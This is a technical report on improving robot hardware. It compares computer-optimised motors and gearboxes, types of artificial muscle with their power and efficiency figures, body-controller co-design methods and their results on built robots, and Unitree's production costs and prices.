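Software can also look for better ways to use existing materials. Topology optimisation divides a part into small cells and decides what each should contain. *The CREATOR Project* (2026) used it to distribute iron, air and a fixed volume of magnet inside a simulated rotor. The best design produced about 35 per cent more torque, but it exceeded the limits for mechanical stress and would have demagnetised its magnets. A design that approximately met both limits produced 15 per cent more torque.

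Huang, Dong and Zhao took their design as far as a working joint. Their software searched for a motor and gearbox together:

1. It simulated 1,000 motor cross-sections for each of seven layouts of windings and magnets, then fitted simple formulas that predict a new motor's performance almost instantly.
2. It calculated the size, weight and efficiency of three types of planetary gearbox, with ratios from 1:1 to 50:1.
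3. It combined motors and gearboxes, kept the best, and recombined their features over 30 generations.
4. For each combination, it found the hip and knee torques that made a simulated leg jump highest.

The joint they built from an earlier run of this search weighs 0.73 kg, 19 per cent less than the DM8009, and its rated torque density is 60 per cent higher. However, they based the rating on a standard limit for current in the wire, without a heat test. The motor also produced 6.8 per cent less torque per ampere than predicted, and correcting for this would reduce the torque density advantage to a little under 50 per cent.

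A test leg jumped 84 cm with the new joints and 75 cm with DM8009 joints, each running at twice its rated torque (52 Nm and 40 Nm). With the new joints at 39 Nm, the leg jumped 74.5 cm, so the extra height came from the extra torque. Much of that torque came from the new joint's gear ratio of 33:1, compared with 9:1 in the DM8009. The higher ratio multiplies the rotor's inertia 13 times as much, which would be a disadvantage in a leg that has to absorb hard landings.

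The DM8009 is also an easy joint to beat. It is about 18 per cent heavier than expected for its peak torque, based on Nguyen and colleagues' survey. The new joint is about 17 per cent lighter than expected, and *X2-N*'s R90 is 37 per cent lighter. The software found a good design, but human engineers may already have better ones.

| Design | Simulated result | Measured on built hardware |
|---|---|---|
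| Rotor in *The CREATOR Project* | 15% more torque within approximate limits | not built |
| Rotors for a car motor | better than the reference design | two rotors matched their simulations, with no measured comparison with the reference |
| Huang, Dong and Zhao's joint | 8% higher jump | 12% higher jump, with 30% more torque |
| Automatically designed planetary gearboxes | higher efficiency than measured | 60–80% efficient, with 0.6° to 2.6° of backlash |

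The car rotors come from *Driving-Cycle-Aware Shape and Topology Optimization of an Interior Permanent Magnet Synchronous Machine* (2026) and the gearboxes from *COMPAct* (2025). The gearboxes' backlash would let a hand 70 cm away wobble by 7 to 32 mm, so a robot maker would need more accurately made gears before using them in an arm.

Redesigned motors can reach robots years before new magnets because suppliers already sell the steel, copper and magnets in quantity and know how these materials behave when hot. The robot maker needs new tools for cutting the steel and winding the copper, and still has to test the gears for wear, but nobody has to build a plant to make a new material. A new magnet requires such a plant, and also a redesigned motor if its strength or coercivity differs from that of neodymium magnets.

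Redesign can also reduce dependence on China's licences. Standard neodymium grades without dysprosium or terbium work up to about 80 °C, so a robot maker that keeps its joints cool enough can avoid both metals by using magnets already on sale.

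## Replacing motors with artificial muscles

An artificial muscle is a material or soft device that contracts or bends in response to voltage, heat, pressure or a chemical reaction. It can pull on a robot's limb directly, without a rotor or gears. Several kinds deliver more power per kilogram than electric motors, but the weight of the pumps, valves or high-voltage electronics they need mostly cancels this advantage. Artificial muscles are more promising for hands and grippers, which need little power and have to touch things gently, than for legs.

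### How the main types contract

A dielectric elastomer is a soft rubber film with a stretchy electrode on each side. A voltage puts opposite charges on the electrodes, which attract each other and squeeze the film, so it gets thinner and spreads sideways. The squeezing pressure is

p = ε × ε₀ × (V / t)²

V is the voltage, t the film's thickness, and ε₀ a constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. The permittivity, ε, measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field, and is about 3 for silicone rubber. A film 50 micrometres thick at 2,500 volts therefore produces about 66 kPa.

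An electrohydraulic muscle has insulating oil between its electrodes. The best-known type, the HASEL actuator, is a plastic pouch of oil with electrodes over part of each face. A voltage pulls the electrodes together, starting at one edge, and pushes the oil into the rest of the pouch, which bulges and shortens. If a spark jumps through the oil, fresh oil can flow into the gap and restore the insulation.

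Shape-memory alloys, usually of nickel and titanium, change their crystal structure when heated. A current warms a stretched wire, which shortens and pulls hard, then relaxes as it cools. Cooling time rises with the square of the wire's thickness. Heat also drives artificial muscles made by twisting nylon fishing line or carbon-nanotube yarn until it coils. As the fibre warms, it widens and untwists slightly, which draws the coils together. *Biomimetic Artificial Muscles Inspired by Nature’s Volume-Change Actuation Mechanisms* (2025) reports contractions of more than 30 per cent.

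Pneumatic and hydraulic muscles mostly follow the McKibben design of the 1950s, a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. Pressurized air or liquid widens the tube, which makes the braid shorten. *Development of a hydraulic-driven, high-power artificial muscle* (2017) describes one 15 mm across that pulls with up to 7 kN. That is a stress of about 40 megapascals (MPa), more than 100 times that of biological muscle.

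The table compares these types. Strain is the change in length as a share of the original length, and stress is force per unit of cross-section. *Artificial Muscles* (Colborn, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the voltages and cycle counts, and *Robotic Artificial Muscles* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues) collects the efficiencies of the heat-driven types. The power figures all exclude pumps, valves and power electronics. The pneumatic and hydraulic efficiencies are for the whole drive.

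| Type | Strain | Stress (MPa) | Power (W/kg) | Efficiency | Response time | Driven by | Cycles to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological muscle | about 20% | 0.3 | 50–500 | 20–25% | 0.05–0.1 s | nerve signals | repairs itself |
| Geared motor | turns instead | – | 100–330 | up to about 80% | milliseconds | tens of volts | 6–21 million strides |
| Dielectric elastomer | 9–11% (3D-printed) | 0.07 (example above) | – | – | milliseconds | 2–5 kV | 150 to several million |
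| Electrohydraulic pouch | 15% in a life test | 0.3 | about 600, peak | – | 0.016 s | 5–10 kV, or 1.1 kV in one design | over 1 million |
| Shape-memory wire | 3–5% | about 170 | – | under 1.3% | seconds, to cool | 70–90 °C | – |
| Twisted fibre | over 30% | – | – | 0.7–1.3% | seconds, to cool | heat | – |
| Pneumatic | 20–30% | – | 400 | 23% | – | compressed air | – |
| Hydraulic | 27–30% | up to 40 | 2,000 | 59% | 0.3 s | water at 1 MPa | over 650,000 |

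Estimates of biological muscle's power per kilogram differ tenfold. *Electrofluidic fiber muscles* (Afsar, 2026) gives 50 W/kg and *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025) gives about 500, probably because the lower figure is for sustained work and the higher one is for short bursts. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* also gives 100 W/kg for electric motors, which is low for a modern robot joint. If the torque of the R90 joint in *X2-N* fell steadily from 120 Nm at rest to zero at 105 rpm, its power would peak at about 330 W/kg, counting the reducer's weight. The figure for the motor's life in strides assumes that the reducer lasts 1,900 to 7,000 hours at 50 strides a minute.

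### Counting the pump, the valves and the battery

Clone Robotics builds robots with water-driven McKibben muscles and publishes enough figures about its robot hand to assess the whole system. A 30 cm muscle fibre weighs 4.8 g. If it contracts by 27 per cent in 0.3 seconds while lifting 1 kg, as the company's figures imply, it delivers 2.6 W, or about 550 W/kg. The hand's 37 muscles would together deliver 98 W.

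| Parts counted | Weight (kg) | Power (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 muscles | 0.18 | 550 |
| Muscles and 37 valves | 1.14 | 86 |
| Muscles, valves and pump unit | 5.44 | 18 |

Even 18 W/kg is an overestimate, because the pump would need about a second to fill all 37 muscles, not 0.3 seconds. A larger robot could share the pump among more muscles, but the pump would still put out at most 110 W.

Low efficiency drains the battery faster. The 70 kg robot in the earlier example had a 2 kWh pack and used 340 W for walking and 150 W for computing. If its motors turn 70 per cent of their electricity into motion, walking takes 238 W of mechanical power. Hydraulic muscles at 59 per cent efficiency would cut the running time from 4.1 hours to 3.6, and pneumatic muscles at 23 per cent would cut it to 1.7. Shape-memory wires at 1.3 per cent would empty the pack in six and a half minutes. Heavy pumps would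 reduce these times further.

Hydraulics have already become less common in legged robots where weight and energy matter. Boston Dynamics replaced its hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024. *An Energy-Efficient Gas–Oil Hybrid Servo Actuator with Single-Chamber Pressure Control* identifies energy efficiency as a critical bottleneck for legged robots, especially hydraulic ones.

### The 2005 forecast

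In *Robots will be of service with muscles, not motors*, Duncheon (2005) predicted that electroactive polymers, plastics that change shape under voltage, would replace motors in service and industrial robots. Duncheon based this on tests by the US defence research agency DARPA and the Californian laboratory SRI International, in which the polymers had a higher power density than motors. Duncheon also cited early pumps and valves from Artificial Muscle, Inc., a company SRI had set up to sell its patented polymer.

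Others were hopeful too. Scientific American (2003) described a challenge to build a polymer-driven arm that could beat a person at arm-wrestling. Three arms competed in March 2005, and a 17-year-old student beat them all.

Bayer bought the company Artificial Muscle in 2010, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. Bayer MaterialScience (2013) later promoted the polymer as a way to make electronic devices imitate a heartbeat or a rolling pinball in the user's hand. Producing those sensations takes small, quick movements and is much easier than bending a knee.

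Doubling the field, V/t, across a polymer film quadruples the pressure on it, but too strong a field causes electrical breakdown. The pressure also thins the film, which strengthens the field and increases the pressure further. In a simple elastic film at constant voltage, this process becomes unstable once the film has lost a third of its thickness.

High voltage makes the electronics bulky and inefficient, although Colborn and colleagues don't consider it a strict barrier. They point out that crystals from stove lighters can generate 2 kV. Thinner films need less voltage but are harder to manufacture. A film 5 micrometres thick needs only 250 volts for the same pressure as the earlier example, but a muscle 1 cm thick then needs 2,000 layers instead of 200. If 99.9 per cent of layers are flawless, 82 per cent of the 200-layer muscles will have no flaws, compared with 14 per cent of the 2,000-layer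 ones.

Fatigue and control are also problems. Colborn and colleagues cite tests in which unprotected acrylic films failed after 150 cycles and protected ones after more than 500,000. A leg taking 50 strides a minute reaches 500,000 cycles in 21 eight-hour shifts. Rubber also creeps under load and follows a different path when it relaxes than when it stretches, so the same voltage can leave the limb in different positions.

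Researchers have paid little attention to building artificial muscles into complete systems. Colborn and colleagues found 6,507 publications on artificial muscles and related actuators from 2015 to 2025, but only 222 of them matched search terms such as power electronics, feedback control and system integration. Motors already run on ordinary battery voltage and need only simple sensors for precise control.

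### Results since 2024

In 2024 a team led from ETH Zurich built a 225 g robotic leg with electrohydraulic muscles. *Electrohydraulic musculoskeletal robotic leg for agile, adaptive, yet energy-efficient locomotion* (Buchner, Fukushima and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leg hopped over sand, gravel and grass and jumped 128 mm, about 40 per cent of its height. Squatting took an average of 0.306 W, compared with 25.3 W for a motor-driven leg of the same weight. Holding a raised position took 0.0094 W, compared with 17 W for the motor-driven leg.

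But the motor-driven leg had no reducers, partly so that its joints would yield as easily as the muscles. A 10:1 reducer would cut the motor's torque tenfold and its heat a hundredfold, from 17 W to about 0.17 W, ignoring friction and the reducer's weight. The muscles would still use less, but the saving would hardly matter to a robot that draws hundreds of watts. The muscle-driven leg also hung from a boom and drew power at up to 10 kV from stationary equipment. Its measured energy use left out losses in a portable voltage converter, which would typically waste about a quarter of the electricity.

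The leg's muscles reached a peak of 580 W/kg, but each contraction delivered at most 7.4 joules per kilogram of muscle. With one contraction per stride at 50 strides a minute, they would average about 6 W/kg. The 70 kg robot would need 39 kg of muscle to supply its 238 W.

A muscle that contains its own pump may be the most useful advance of 2026. MIT News' *A new type of electrically driven artificial muscle fiber* describes how researchers at the MIT Media Lab and Politecnico di Bari placed a thin tubular pump between two McKibben fibres. An electric field injects charge into the liquid, and the resulting ions drag the liquid from one fibre to the other, so one contracts as the other relaxes. The team had to pressurise the liquid beforehand because bubbles could otherwise form at the pump's inlet and cause electrical breakdown.

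Afsar reports a power of 50 W/kg, a contraction of 20 per cent and a response time of 0.3 seconds. A bundle weighing about 20 g lifted 4 kg by 30 mm. Twenty-three such bundles, weighing 460 g in total and attached 5 cm from the joint, could supply the 44 Nm that the 30 kg robot in an earlier example needed to stand on one bent knee. But at 50 W/kg they would deliver only 23 W, enough to raise the robot by 8 cm a second, which is too slow for a small humanoid's leg.

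Clone Robotics has made much larger promises. According to The Rundown Robotics' *Clone's $20K synthetic human*, it plans a torso that can use tools by late 2026, a walking robot by 2027 and robot butlers in hotels by 2028, at less than $20,000 each. McKay's *Meet Clone Alpha* reported that the company took preorders for 279 robots before showing the model in action, and R&D World noted that a rig supported an earlier prototype in its public demonstrations. Clone Robotics says its muscle responds in less than 50 milliseconds, but the page on its hand lists a contraction time of 0.3 seconds. That page also lists a minimum life of 650,000 cycles, which would cover 27 shifts of walking.

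### Hands, grippers and safe contact

Vito Cacucciolo, one of the fibre muscle's developers, told MIT News that motors are hard to pack densely and tend to concentrate weight near the joints they drive. Designers can spread muscle fibres through a limb instead. This matters most in a hand, where the parts for two dozen movements must fit in a small space. *A Sensorless, Inherently Compliant Anthropomorphic Musculoskeletal Hand Driven by Electrohydraulic Actuators* (2026) describes a hand whose muscles sit in the forearm and pull the fingers by tendons. The muscles' electrical current also provides information about the grip, which could reduce the need for touch sensors.

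Soft muscles give way when they hit something, whereas a motor-driven joint often depends on software to react in time. *Biomimetic Artificial Muscles* describes an air-driven gripper that can vary its stiffness 56-fold and hold a 1 g grape or a 1 kg object. *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots* (DeGeurin, November 2026) reports that a University of Pennsylvania team used a new soft muscle to make a robot hand strike piano keys with varying force.

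Efficiency also matters less in a hand. If a robot's hands need an average of 5 W of mechanical power, pneumatic muscles would draw about 15 W more than motors and shorten the 70 kg robot's running time by only about seven minutes. The compressor would still add weight, but a gripper on a factory arm can use the building's air supply.

Motors remain popular even in robot hands because they are compact and cheap to maintain. Electrohydraulic muscles are still weak for their size. *Bioinspired activation strategies for Peano-HASEL artificial muscle* puts the force of a typical one at 15 to 40 newtons, compared with more than 200 for a human muscle of similar shape, so a designer would have to stack at least five to match it. A compromise is to keep the motor and make only the moving part soft. *Architected Soft Actuators for Artificial Musculoskeletal Systems* describes a servo motor that twists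 a printed rubber structure, which can push or pull up to 17 times its own weight without a pump or high voltage.

### Where AI can help

Materials that work at lower voltages are a good target for AI, because software can search molecules and mixtures, and a laboratory can quickly measure how samples respond to voltage. Colborn and colleagues report that replacing a standard plastic film with a more easily polarised one cut the voltage needed by a factor of about five to six and a half. Another muscle, filled with a strongly polarised liquid crystal, moved visibly at 18 volts and contracted by 19 per cent at 200 volts. Researchers still know little about how well such materials withstand heat and long use.

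Software can also search for better muscle shapes. ETH Zurich's *One small leap for a muscle, one giant step for robotics* (2026) describes small robots driven by living mouse muscle on a soft gel frame. The team designed the muscle and frame together in simulation, and the resulting muscles moved up to 11 times as far as earlier ones with a similar amount of tissue. Living muscle is a poor choice for a working robot because it needs a constant supply of nutrients, but the same approach could improve synthetic muscles.

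Control is another problem that suits machine learning. *Nonlinear Spectral Modeling and Control of Soft-Robotic Muscles from Data* (2026) presents a method that uses measurements of the hardware, including its manufacturing flaws, to learn how a joint with opposing electrohydraulic muscles behaves.

Heat-driven muscles are heat engines, so one that works between 25 and 90 °C can turn at most 18 per cent of its heat into work, whatever materials a search finds. With muscles that reached this limit, the 70 kg robot would run for about 1.4 hours, a third as long as with motors.

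Life tests also take time. Electrohydraulic muscles have survived a million cycles with a 150 g load, but a walking robot's muscles would need to survive about 21 million to match a reducer that lasts 7,000 hours. At five contractions a second, that test would take 49 days, and it would provide little evidence of how the muscles withstand years of exposure to moisture and dirt.

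## Designing robot bodies and drives by computer

A robot maker can change a robot's leg lengths, springs and gear ratios without waiting for a new motor or artificial muscle, and software can search these options quickly. In *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), Boekel, Ding and Della Santina cut the energy a small quadruped used per metre by 19 per cent on one task and 36 per cent on another. Nearly all the measured gains so far come from small research machines. Engineers, rather than software, still seem to be mainly responsible for the shape of commercial humanoids.

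### A search inside a search

Engineers usually settle a robot's body first and program it afterwards. But a longer leg may need a different gait, so a good body can perform badly with a controller meant for another one. Co-design optimises the body and the controller together, by nesting one search inside another:

1. Choose the body's parameters.
2. Find the best controller for that body, often by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in simulation.
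3. Score the body and controller together on a task.
4. Change the body and repeat.

Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025), in *House of Dextra*, write this as a pair of equations. With d for the body, π for the controller and J for the score, they amount to

best body = argmax over d of J(d, π\*(d)), where π\*(d) = argmax over π of J(d, π)

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest score.

For a walking leg, d might consist of the thigh length l₁, the shank length l₂, the gear ratio N, the motor mass and the battery mass. If the aim is range, the score is the energy used per metre, and lower is better:

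energy per metre = (motor heat + mechanical work + electronics) / distance

Boekel and colleagues calculate a motor's heat as (τ / K)² × R, where τ is its torque, K its torque per ampere and R the resistance of its windings. The search also has to respect limits like these:

| Limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Torque | joint torque ≤ N × the motor's peak torque |
| Speed | N × joint speed ≤ the motor's top speed |
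| Heat | average motor heat ≤ the heat it can shed |
| Range | battery mass × specific energy ≥ energy per metre × required distance |
| Weight | the legs carry the frame, motors and battery |
| Space | l₁ and l₂ fit the body, and the legs don't collide |

### How the score changes the best gear ratio

The 30 kg robot's weight acts 15 cm from the knee. Suppose each of its knee motors has a peak torque of 8 Nm, a top speed of 2,000 rpm (209 radians a second) and a rotor inertia of 0.00017 kg m², and gives off (torque / 0.4)² watts of heat.

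To jump, the robot pushes off with both legs through a distance of 20 cm. The legs push too weakly if the gear ratio, N, is low, but if it is high the motors reach top speed too early, which limits take-off speed to 209 × 0.15 / N metres a second. The best ratio is about 10:1, where these two limits meet.

Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s, taking two steps a second, and the standing knee carries a steady 20 Nm. The motor must supply 20/N Nm, so it produces 2,500/N² watts of heat. In each step the swinging knee bends and straightens at up to 6 radians a second. If the robot recovers none of the energy it puts into spinning up the rotor, this motion uses another 0.0122 × N² watts. At 1 m/s, power in watts is numerically equal to energy in joules per metre.

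| Gear ratio | Jump height (cm) | Knee losses when walking (J/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 26 |
| 15 | 22 | 14 |
| 21 | 11 | 11 |
| 30 | 6 | 14 |

The design that walks best has a gear ratio of 21:1 but jumps only 11 cm, while the design that jumps best wastes more than twice as much energy in its knees when it walks. Software can easily find either ratio, but somebody has to decide how much jumping matters compared with walking.

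Scoring designs on a single task can lead to extreme results. *Evolutionary Continuous Adaptive RL-Powered Co-Design for Humanoid Chin-Up Performance* (2025) optimised the drives of a humanoid called RH5 for chin-ups. The search cut the pitch of the hip and knee screws from 10 mm to 2.85 mm, making those joints about 3.5 times slower, which would seriously handicap a robot that also has to run.

Sometimes the limits on a design leave almost no choice of gear ratio. *RAIBO2* (Lee, Youm and colleagues, 2025) describes a quadruped that ran a marathon on one battery charge. Its motors needed a ratio of at least 6.41:1 for continuous torque and 7.09:1 for peak torque, but at most 7.34:1 for speed. The team used 7.15:1.

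### Six ways to search

Evolutionary methods make random changes to a population of designs, keep the best and repeat. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack's Golem project built physical crawling machines from designs evolved by a computer. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, note that such methods can require simulating thousands or even millions of robots to produce one worth building.

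Matthews and colleagues used gradients instead. A differentiable simulator can calculate how a small change to each part of the body would affect the robot's speed, and software can then change all the parts at once to make the robot faster. Their program started with a random block of soft material and reached a walking design in ten attempts, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. The method moved holes and air-driven muscles around inside the block, and the researchers warn that it may not extend easily to metal parts and rotary motors.

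A design grammar is a set of rules for joining parts that limits the search to bodies somebody could assemble. Fay and colleagues' grammar for robot hands allows three to five fingers, several types of fingertip and real servo motors. They also trained controllers that each worked for thousands of different hands, which let them score a new hand without training a controller from scratch. Their search took 6.5 hours and found a hand that turned objects at 3.3 radians a second in simulation. RoboGrammar, an earlier grammar-based method, took 23 hours and reached 0.26 radians a second.

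Boekel and colleagues also trained one controller for many bodies by giving it the leg dimensions as an input. Training took between 15 minutes and two hours on a desktop graphics card. Training a separate controller for each body, even at 15 minutes each, would have taken 25 hours for the first 100 candidates alone. An evolutionary method, run for comparison, produced a body that used 4 per cent less energy than theirs on one task and 3 per cent more on the other. The two methods produced quite different bodies, so there may be many good designs, and the choice of method may matter less than the choice of parameters.

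Diffusion models, the technology behind AI image generators, can propose shapes that no list of parameters would include. *Transformer Transformer* (2026) uses one model to generate bodies and predict how they will move. Language models can write a design as text and revise it after a simulation. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), which calls for more co-design of humanoids, cites one such system, LASeR. Design by language models has the least evidence from built robots.

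| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | odd design spaces, any simulator | many simulations |
| Gradients | soft bodies and smooth changes | can settle on a merely local best |
| Design grammar | robots made from standard parts | finds nothing outside its rules |
| One controller for many bodies | legs and hands that are hard to control | favours bodies that suit this controller |
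| Diffusion model | free-form shapes | many shapes that nobody can build |
| Language model | early ideas, writing design files | no built-in grasp of forces |

### Which gains survived construction

Matthews and colleagues cast their walker in silicone and pumped air through it. They dusted the robot and the ground with cornstarch to match the friction in the simulator. The robot moved significantly faster than a random body, but that is a very weak baseline, and they did not compare it with a human design.

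In *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, Kim, Wang and Rus of MIT started with their own design for a jumping robot and let a diffusion model reshape its links and foot. MIT's *Using generative AI to help robots jump higher and land safely* explains that the user picks which parts the model may change. With new links the robot jumped 55 cm instead of 39 cm. With a new foot it landed safely in 22 of 25 trials, compared with 1 of 25 for the original. But the new foot was heavier, and the robot with both changes jumped 42 cm, only 8 per cent higher than the original.

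Fay and colleagues built their best hand, which has three fingers, and compared it with a human-like hand. Both worked without cameras or touch sensors. The three-fingered hand turned 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, and the human-like one turned three. This difference applies to only one task. When the software designed hands for picking objects up, the best ones had five fingers.

Boekel and colleagues' quadruped, Dogger, weighs 6.5 kg and has printed legs with a spring at each knee. The search optimised three leg lengths and two spring settings. For an inspection task, in which the robot alternately walked and stood still, optimising the lengths alone saved 1 per cent of the energy in simulation, the springs alone 7 per cent, and both together 13 per cent. The built robot saved 19 per cent. Because its electronics used about half the energy, the saving in the legs alone was about 37 per cent.

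A robot that uses 19 per cent less energy per metre goes 23 per cent farther on the same battery. Battery cells improving by 2.5 per cent a year would take about eight years to provide the same gain. However, Dogger's baseline had medium-length legs and no working springs, so a robot that engineers had already tuned would probably gain less.

The best legs also depended on the job. The legs optimised for carrying a load saved 36 per cent on that task, but those optimised for inspection saved only 24 per cent on it. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) similarly reports that a robot that could adjust its own legs worked better with short legs on difficult ground and long ones on easy ground.

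*Transformer Transformer* reports the clearest gain over an established robot. A version of the two-armed research robot ALOHA, optimised and built for the study, followed the intended hand movements with over 70 per cent less error than the original.

*BRIDGE* (2026) applies co-design to a whole humanoid robot 88 cm tall. The software starts with the smallest motor that could fit each joint and trains controllers to copy human movements. If a movement fails because a motor is too weak, the software installs a larger one, recalculates the robot's dimensions and weight, and tests every movement again. In simulation, the final design completed 94.8 per cent of the movements, compared with 92.7 per cent for the best of three existing small humanoids. The physical robot can dance and do a backflip, but the team did not compare it with the other three.

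| Built robot | Compared with | Gain in simulation | Gain when built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicone walker | random body | from almost no movement to 0.5 body lengths a second | faster than the random body |
| Jumping robot, new links | the team's own design | 61% higher | 41% higher |
| Three-fingered hand | human-like hand | turns objects 2.5 times as fast | turned 15 of 17 objects, not 3 |
| Dogger, inspection | middling legs, no springs | 13% less energy per metre | 19% less |
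| Dogger, carrying a load | middling legs, no springs | 34% less energy per metre | 36% less |
| Optimised ALOHA | original ALOHA | – | over 70% less error |
| *BRIDGE* humanoid | three small humanoids | 2 to 7 points more movements completed | no measured comparison |

In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built three computer-designed robots and one human-designed quadruped from the same self-contained modules. They ran all four outdoors without retraining them. Five modules can form about 100 billion different bodies, but the most efficient robot they tested on hard, open ground was a single rolling module.

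The quadruped RAIBO2 is a stronger example of what human engineers can do. Its engineers measured where it loses energy, then improved the motors, gears, electronics and gait. It travels about three times as far per watt-hour as the trend for other quadrupeds would predict. At 3 m/s, the circuits that drive its motors accounted for 27 per cent of the losses. A search that varied only leg lengths and springs could not have reduced those circuit losses directly.

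### Why designs fail outside the simulator

Every simulator overestimates the performance of some designs, and a search tends to pick those designs. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, but the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The top-scoring design will typically appear about 32 per cent better than average but perform no better than the others when built. Searching more designs increases this overestimate unless the simulator also improves.

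Simulation errors are often systematic. Kim and colleagues' robots jumped only about half as high as in simulation, although the designs ranked in the same order. The simulator treated the lower links as rigid, but they bent at take-off, which may have helped the robot jump by storing energy. Yu and colleagues note that designs optimised to slide along a simulated floor work only if the real surface is just right.

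Designers can reduce these errors by varying friction, weight and sensor noise during training, so that a design can't depend on one exact value. The *BRIDGE* team also used measured torque limits instead of the manufacturers' peak figures. Tests run only in simulation cannot reveal such errors. *Bridging Body and Brain* (2026) evaluates its method on twelve simulated tasks. *DiffuseBot* (2023), an earlier diffusion method for soft robots, uses simulated tasks whose units don't correspond to real ones, though its designers also built a gripper.

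A search also optimises only what its score measures. Scoring only jump height would make links thinner and lighter until nobody could make them, so Kim and colleagues gave a score of zero to any link with less than 40 per cent of the original's cross-section. Their motor stood outside the robot and pulled a cable, so the search did not have to account for the motor's size, weight or cooling. Boekel and colleagues kept belts and electronics out of Dogger's legs, which made the legs easy to swap but avoided the problem of running wires through a moving joint. None of the scores for these robots included wear, so a design that saved energy by working its gears harder would score better even if the gears failed sooner.

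### How long each new version takes

Fay and colleagues needed about 21 hours to produce a new hand: 6.5 for the search, 12 for printing, 0.8 for assembly and 2 for transferring the controller to the real hand. Larger robots need stronger parts, which take longer to make. The other rows of the table give rough assumed times for custom metal parts and for plastic parts that need a new steel mould. Actual times vary widely between suppliers.

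| Process | Design | Making the parts | Assembly and testing | Rounds a year | Rounds a year with instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing, small hand | 6.5 hours | 12 hours | 2.8 hours | 410 | 590 |
| Machining | 1 week | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 | 13 |
| Injection moulding | 1 week | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The printing row applies only if people work around the clock. A team that completes one round per working day completes about 250 a year, and faster design software would not raise that number. For moulded parts, even instant design would add only half a round a year.

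As with life tests of cells, spending more lets a team try more designs in each round but doesn't make the rounds faster. Modular bodies help more, because a team can replace one part and keep the rest. Dogger's legs come off without detaching a motor, and Yu and colleagues' modules bolt together in new arrangements. Better simulation also helps if it lets a company skip a round of metal parts. The company would still have to test the final version's durability, which can take longer than several rounds of machining.

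### Commercial humanoids

The largest recent jump in humanoid performance seems to have come from ordinary engineering. In April 2026 Lightning, a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished Beijing's half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds (Scientific American, 2026). The previous year's best robot took more than 160 minutes. An Honor engineer quoted in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) said the team had modelled the robot on outstanding athletes, giving it legs about 95 cm long, and had developed most of the liquid cooling in-house.

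De (2026), in *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon*, explains why cooling matters. To run faster, a robot has to push off harder in less time and swing its legs forward more quickly, so its motors need more torque and give off more heat. De adds that Honor's rival Unitree reportedly had to put an ice pack on its robot's back. A design search that scored only speed or energy could easily have missed this problem.

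The published evidence suggests that co-design has mainly changed small research machines. *BRIDGE*'s designers believed in September 2026 that theirs was the first co-design method for humanoids that worked for both the physical robot and its controller, and their robot weighs only 13 kg. Honor and other companies may have used optimisation software without saying so.

Companies have practical reasons to be slow in adopting co-design. A general-purpose humanoid has to walk, lift, climb and survive falls, and there is no agreed way to combine these abilities into one score. Its maker also has to choose from the motors and reducers that suppliers can deliver in quantity. Co-design is likely to be useful sooner for machines with one job, such as a quadruped that patrols a fixed route or a gripper that packs one product, because their makers can specify exactly what a better body would do.

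## Lowering the cost of robots: production scale and new materials

Robots have become cheaper mainly because their makers build more of them, build smaller ones and accept less profit on each. New materials have had little visible effect on prices so far. In lithium-ion cells, by contrast, advances in chemistry and materials science account for about half of the fall in cost between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. A new material could save the most money in robots by making their joints last longer.

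### What robots sell for and what they cost to make

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and quadrupeds, had to publish its sales and costs before it sold shares to the public in August 2026. Dividing the totals in Unitree's prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), by the number of robots sold gives these averages:

| Robots | Year | Number sold | Average price (yuan) | Average production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
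| Humanoids | 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 |
| Humanoids | 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 |
| Humanoids | 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 |
| Quadrupeds | 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 |
| Quadrupeds | 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,600 |
| Quadrupeds | 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 |

In 2025, the average humanoid sold for $24,500 and cost $9,000 to make. The average quadruped sold for $4,500 and cost $1,900 (at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar).

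Between 2024 and 2025, the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 94,000 yuan, but the average production cost fell by only 18,800 yuan. The other four fifths of the price cut came out of Unitree's profit. The average production cost fell partly because the G1, which is smaller and cheaper to build, soon outsold Unitree's first humanoid, the full-sized H1. Because the averages combine both models, they don't measure how much cheaper either one became.

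List prices can be misleading too. The G1 went on sale in May 2024 from 85,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. The average humanoid sold in 2025 cost almost twice that, probably because many customers chose better-equipped versions or full-sized models. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese quadrupeds now start at about $1,600 and that their makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90 per cent, but a $1,600 robot is much simpler than an industrial Spot.

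Unitree's quadrupeds are better evidence of falling costs. From 2023 to 2025 their average price fell by about 8,000 yuan and their production cost by about 8,400. Unitree attributes most of the saving to better production methods and some to cheaper purchasing as volumes grew, and doesn't mention new materials. In *募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, a report on the share sale, Zheng (2026) adds that the company keeps costs down by developing its own core parts. The mix of models changed here too, so the averages are only a rough guide.

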